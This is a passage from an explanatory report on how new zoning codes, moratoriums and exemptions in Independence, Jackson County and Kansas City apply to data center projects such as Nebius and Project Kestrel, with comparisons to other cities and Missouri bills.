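The restrictions change the most for new campuses. In Independence, the council could refuse Nebius tax breaks but apparently couldn't stop it from using the land for a data center. Daniel Moorehead, a leader of the residents' group Independence GUARD Alliance, complained in August that the zoning that had allowed Nebius would also allow any other data center. A company that wanted to build the same thing next year would need the council's permission even if it asked for no tax breaks.

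Independence blocks the 4-megawatt facility during the pause, then allows it without a council vote. Kansas City generally requires a permit for it, even though the city's rules are older and in some ways looser. Independence's approach seems sensible for a facility this small, which would draw less than half a percent of the power Nebius plans for its first two phases. Developers also can't easily exploit the exemption, because they would have to split a 100-megawatt project into at least 20 facilities to avoid a council vote.

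The new rules hardly affect Phase 3 of a data center campus on the site of Google's Project Mica. In a master-planned development, the city approves the overall plan first and then checks that each phase fits it. Kansas City's plan commission recommended Phase 3 on November 19, 2025, as part of its consent agenda, the list of items it passes together. It did so "with little deliberation," according to the UMKC Center for Neighborhoods.

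The commission had heard the proposed zoning code seven weeks earlier, so its members knew the city was about to get stricter. But they probably had little to decide, because the city has already made the important decision by the time a big campus reaches its third phase.

### How much is already approved

Nebius's first two phases would draw as much power as ten of the 100-megawatt campuses in the example. Nebius, Google, Meta and the projects on the Kansas side will bring the area a lot more data centers even if every local government refuses every new application.

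It is less clear whether the restrictions cover Project Kestrel. Port KC announced the campus, which KCUR puts at $100 billion, five months before the new code, but Port KC grants tax breaks, not zoning. Any part of Kestrel that didn't have an approved development plan by January may now need a council vote. The pause that Mayor Lucas wants could also apply to it, depending on how the council wrote the exemptions.

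Exempting earlier projects is partly a matter of fairness, because a company that followed the rules and started building can reasonably complain if the city changes them halfway through. It also makes lawsuits less likely. But the residents who fought hardest for the rules benefit least from them. Howard Hoff, an opponent of Nebius, told KSHB 41 that he didn't think they could do anything more in Independence, but that their efforts might "save another community" (*Jackson County Legislature approves 180-day moratorium on processing data center land use*, 2026).

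### Moving to the next city

Justin Murray, an architect whose firm specializes in data centers, was one of the few people to testify against Kansas City's zoning change. He argued that the code wouldn't reduce demand and that developers could build elsewhere, taking the construction jobs and taxes with them. Kara Lowe, who runs the KC Tech Council, made a similar point about pauses in general, telling Ledonne that "the projects will need to go somewhere."

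Murray and Lowe both speak for industries that want more data centers, but their argument has some geographic support. Lawrence, Kansas, about 40 miles west of Kansas City, already allowed data centers under its code, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence could be a landing spot for data centers*. The article also discusses Cloverleaf, the developer that faced the petition in Tonganoxie.

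A developer who gives up on Jackson County could move to Johnson County, Kansas, without changing utilities, because Evergy serves both states on similar terms. The developer might also pay less tax, because Kansas doesn't tax servers as property.

However, developers have fewer places to move to. Douglas County, which surrounds Lawrence, has put data centers on hold until it writes regulations, but without a formal moratorium. Its planners call this a "de facto pause," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *No moratorium but no green light*. Sedgwick and Saline counties, farther away in Kansas, have official moratoriums. Harvey County has one too, although it had no applications. Its planning director, Karen Rothe, said a moratorium was the clearest way to tell developers not to apply for now.

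A pause in a single city probably just moves projects elsewhere. If most of a region pauses, developers have to go much farther or accept stricter terms. The Kansas City area is somewhere in between. De Soto and Edgerton are still approving projects, and Gardner declined to pause. Nobody has yet identified a developer that moved because of one of the 2026 rules, so the size of the effect is a guess.

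### What happens when the pauses end

Jackson County's pause could run slightly past December 19 if the ordinance took effect after the vote. As of December 5, neither the county nor Independence appeared to have extended its pause.

Independence may not need to extend its pause. The city used the time to write rules, and the 5-megawatt requirement will still apply in January. Letting the pause expire would mainly reopen the city to small data centers and let developers of large ones ask for a council vote.

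Jackson County, which was still gathering residents' views in October, has more at stake. If the pause lapses before the legislature adopts new rules, developers will face the same code they would have faced in June. One speaker at the county's hearing claimed that this code doesn't allow data centers. If so, an expired pause would matter much less, but the county presumably wouldn't have imposed one if its lawyers were confident of that.

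Other cities have extended their pauses. Lexington, Kentucky, passed a moratorium in June 2026 and extended it in October by about a year (City of Lexington, *Data Centers in Lexington*, 2026). The council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5-0 on November 9 to keep its pause until June 30, 2027. Extensions are politically easy at the moment. By the day after the midterms, voters had backed tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local data center measures decided in 2026, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

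Missouri's earlier pauses have had different results. Peculiar began with a 100-day pause in August 2024 and banned data centers the same year. St. Charles, near St. Louis, adopted a one-year pause in August 2025 after residents objected to a roughly $1 billion proposal called Project Cumulus. The developer withdrew before the council voted on the project. City staff then drafted a permanent rule that would have effectively banned data centers by leaving them off the list of allowed uses, but the planning commission tabled it. By late April 2026, with four months of the pause left, *Missouri Moratoria* had found no final replacement.

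### Time and bargaining power

Supporters can fairly argue that a pause is useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A small city may have only a few planners and no experience with a campus that uses as much power as the whole town, and a few months without new applications gives them time to learn. Independence is the best local example, because its council postponed a draft that the planning commission found incomplete and still finished before the deadline. Without a pause, a developer could have applied under the old zoning while the council debated the new zoning.

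Kansas City wrote its January code without pausing data center projects, so a pause isn't strictly necessary, but big projects kept moving forward while the city worked on the code.

The bargaining argument depends more on what follows the pause. During a pause, a city can't offer a developer anything, and a company in a hurry may leave. Once the council has a permanent right to refuse, it can ask for money, quieter equipment or a greater distance from homes, and the developer has to take the request seriously. Independence's August draft would have gone further by requiring a benefit agreement from any company that received incentives. A pause may put a city in a position to bargain, although Caisley treats bargaining as an alternative to a pause.

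Boone writes that a moratorium is a signal to developers, and that such signals "travel fast." If a city pushes its restrictions too far, developers may not come back to bargain, which is a problem only if the city wants the revenue from a data center.

### State bills

A state legislature could override all these local rules or replace them with its own. As of December 5, no bill to cancel local limits on data centers appears to be pending in Missouri or Kansas, but both legislatures convene in January and members could still introduce one.

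*House Bill No. 3369*, which Representative Murray introduced in the Missouri House for the 2026 session, would have stopped data center applications until August 28, 2027. It would not have affected Kansas City, because it applied only in "a city not within a county," which in Missouri law means St. Louis. Like the local pauses, it exempted earlier applications, in this case any submitted before August 28, 2026, even incomplete or informal ones, so a developer could have protected a project by sending in a rough proposal before then.

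The bill didn't become law. In the spring, the Missouri House was also discussing statewide guidelines for how much water and energy data centers use, Government Technology reported. Depending on how legislators wrote them, those guidelines could fill a gap in Kansas City's code or prevent cities from setting stricter limits.

An override in 2027 would have little effect on the current pauses in Jackson County and Independence, because both will end before Missouri's legislature returns unless local officials extend them. It would be a much bigger threat to the council votes that Kansas City and Independence now require, because those requirements have no end date.
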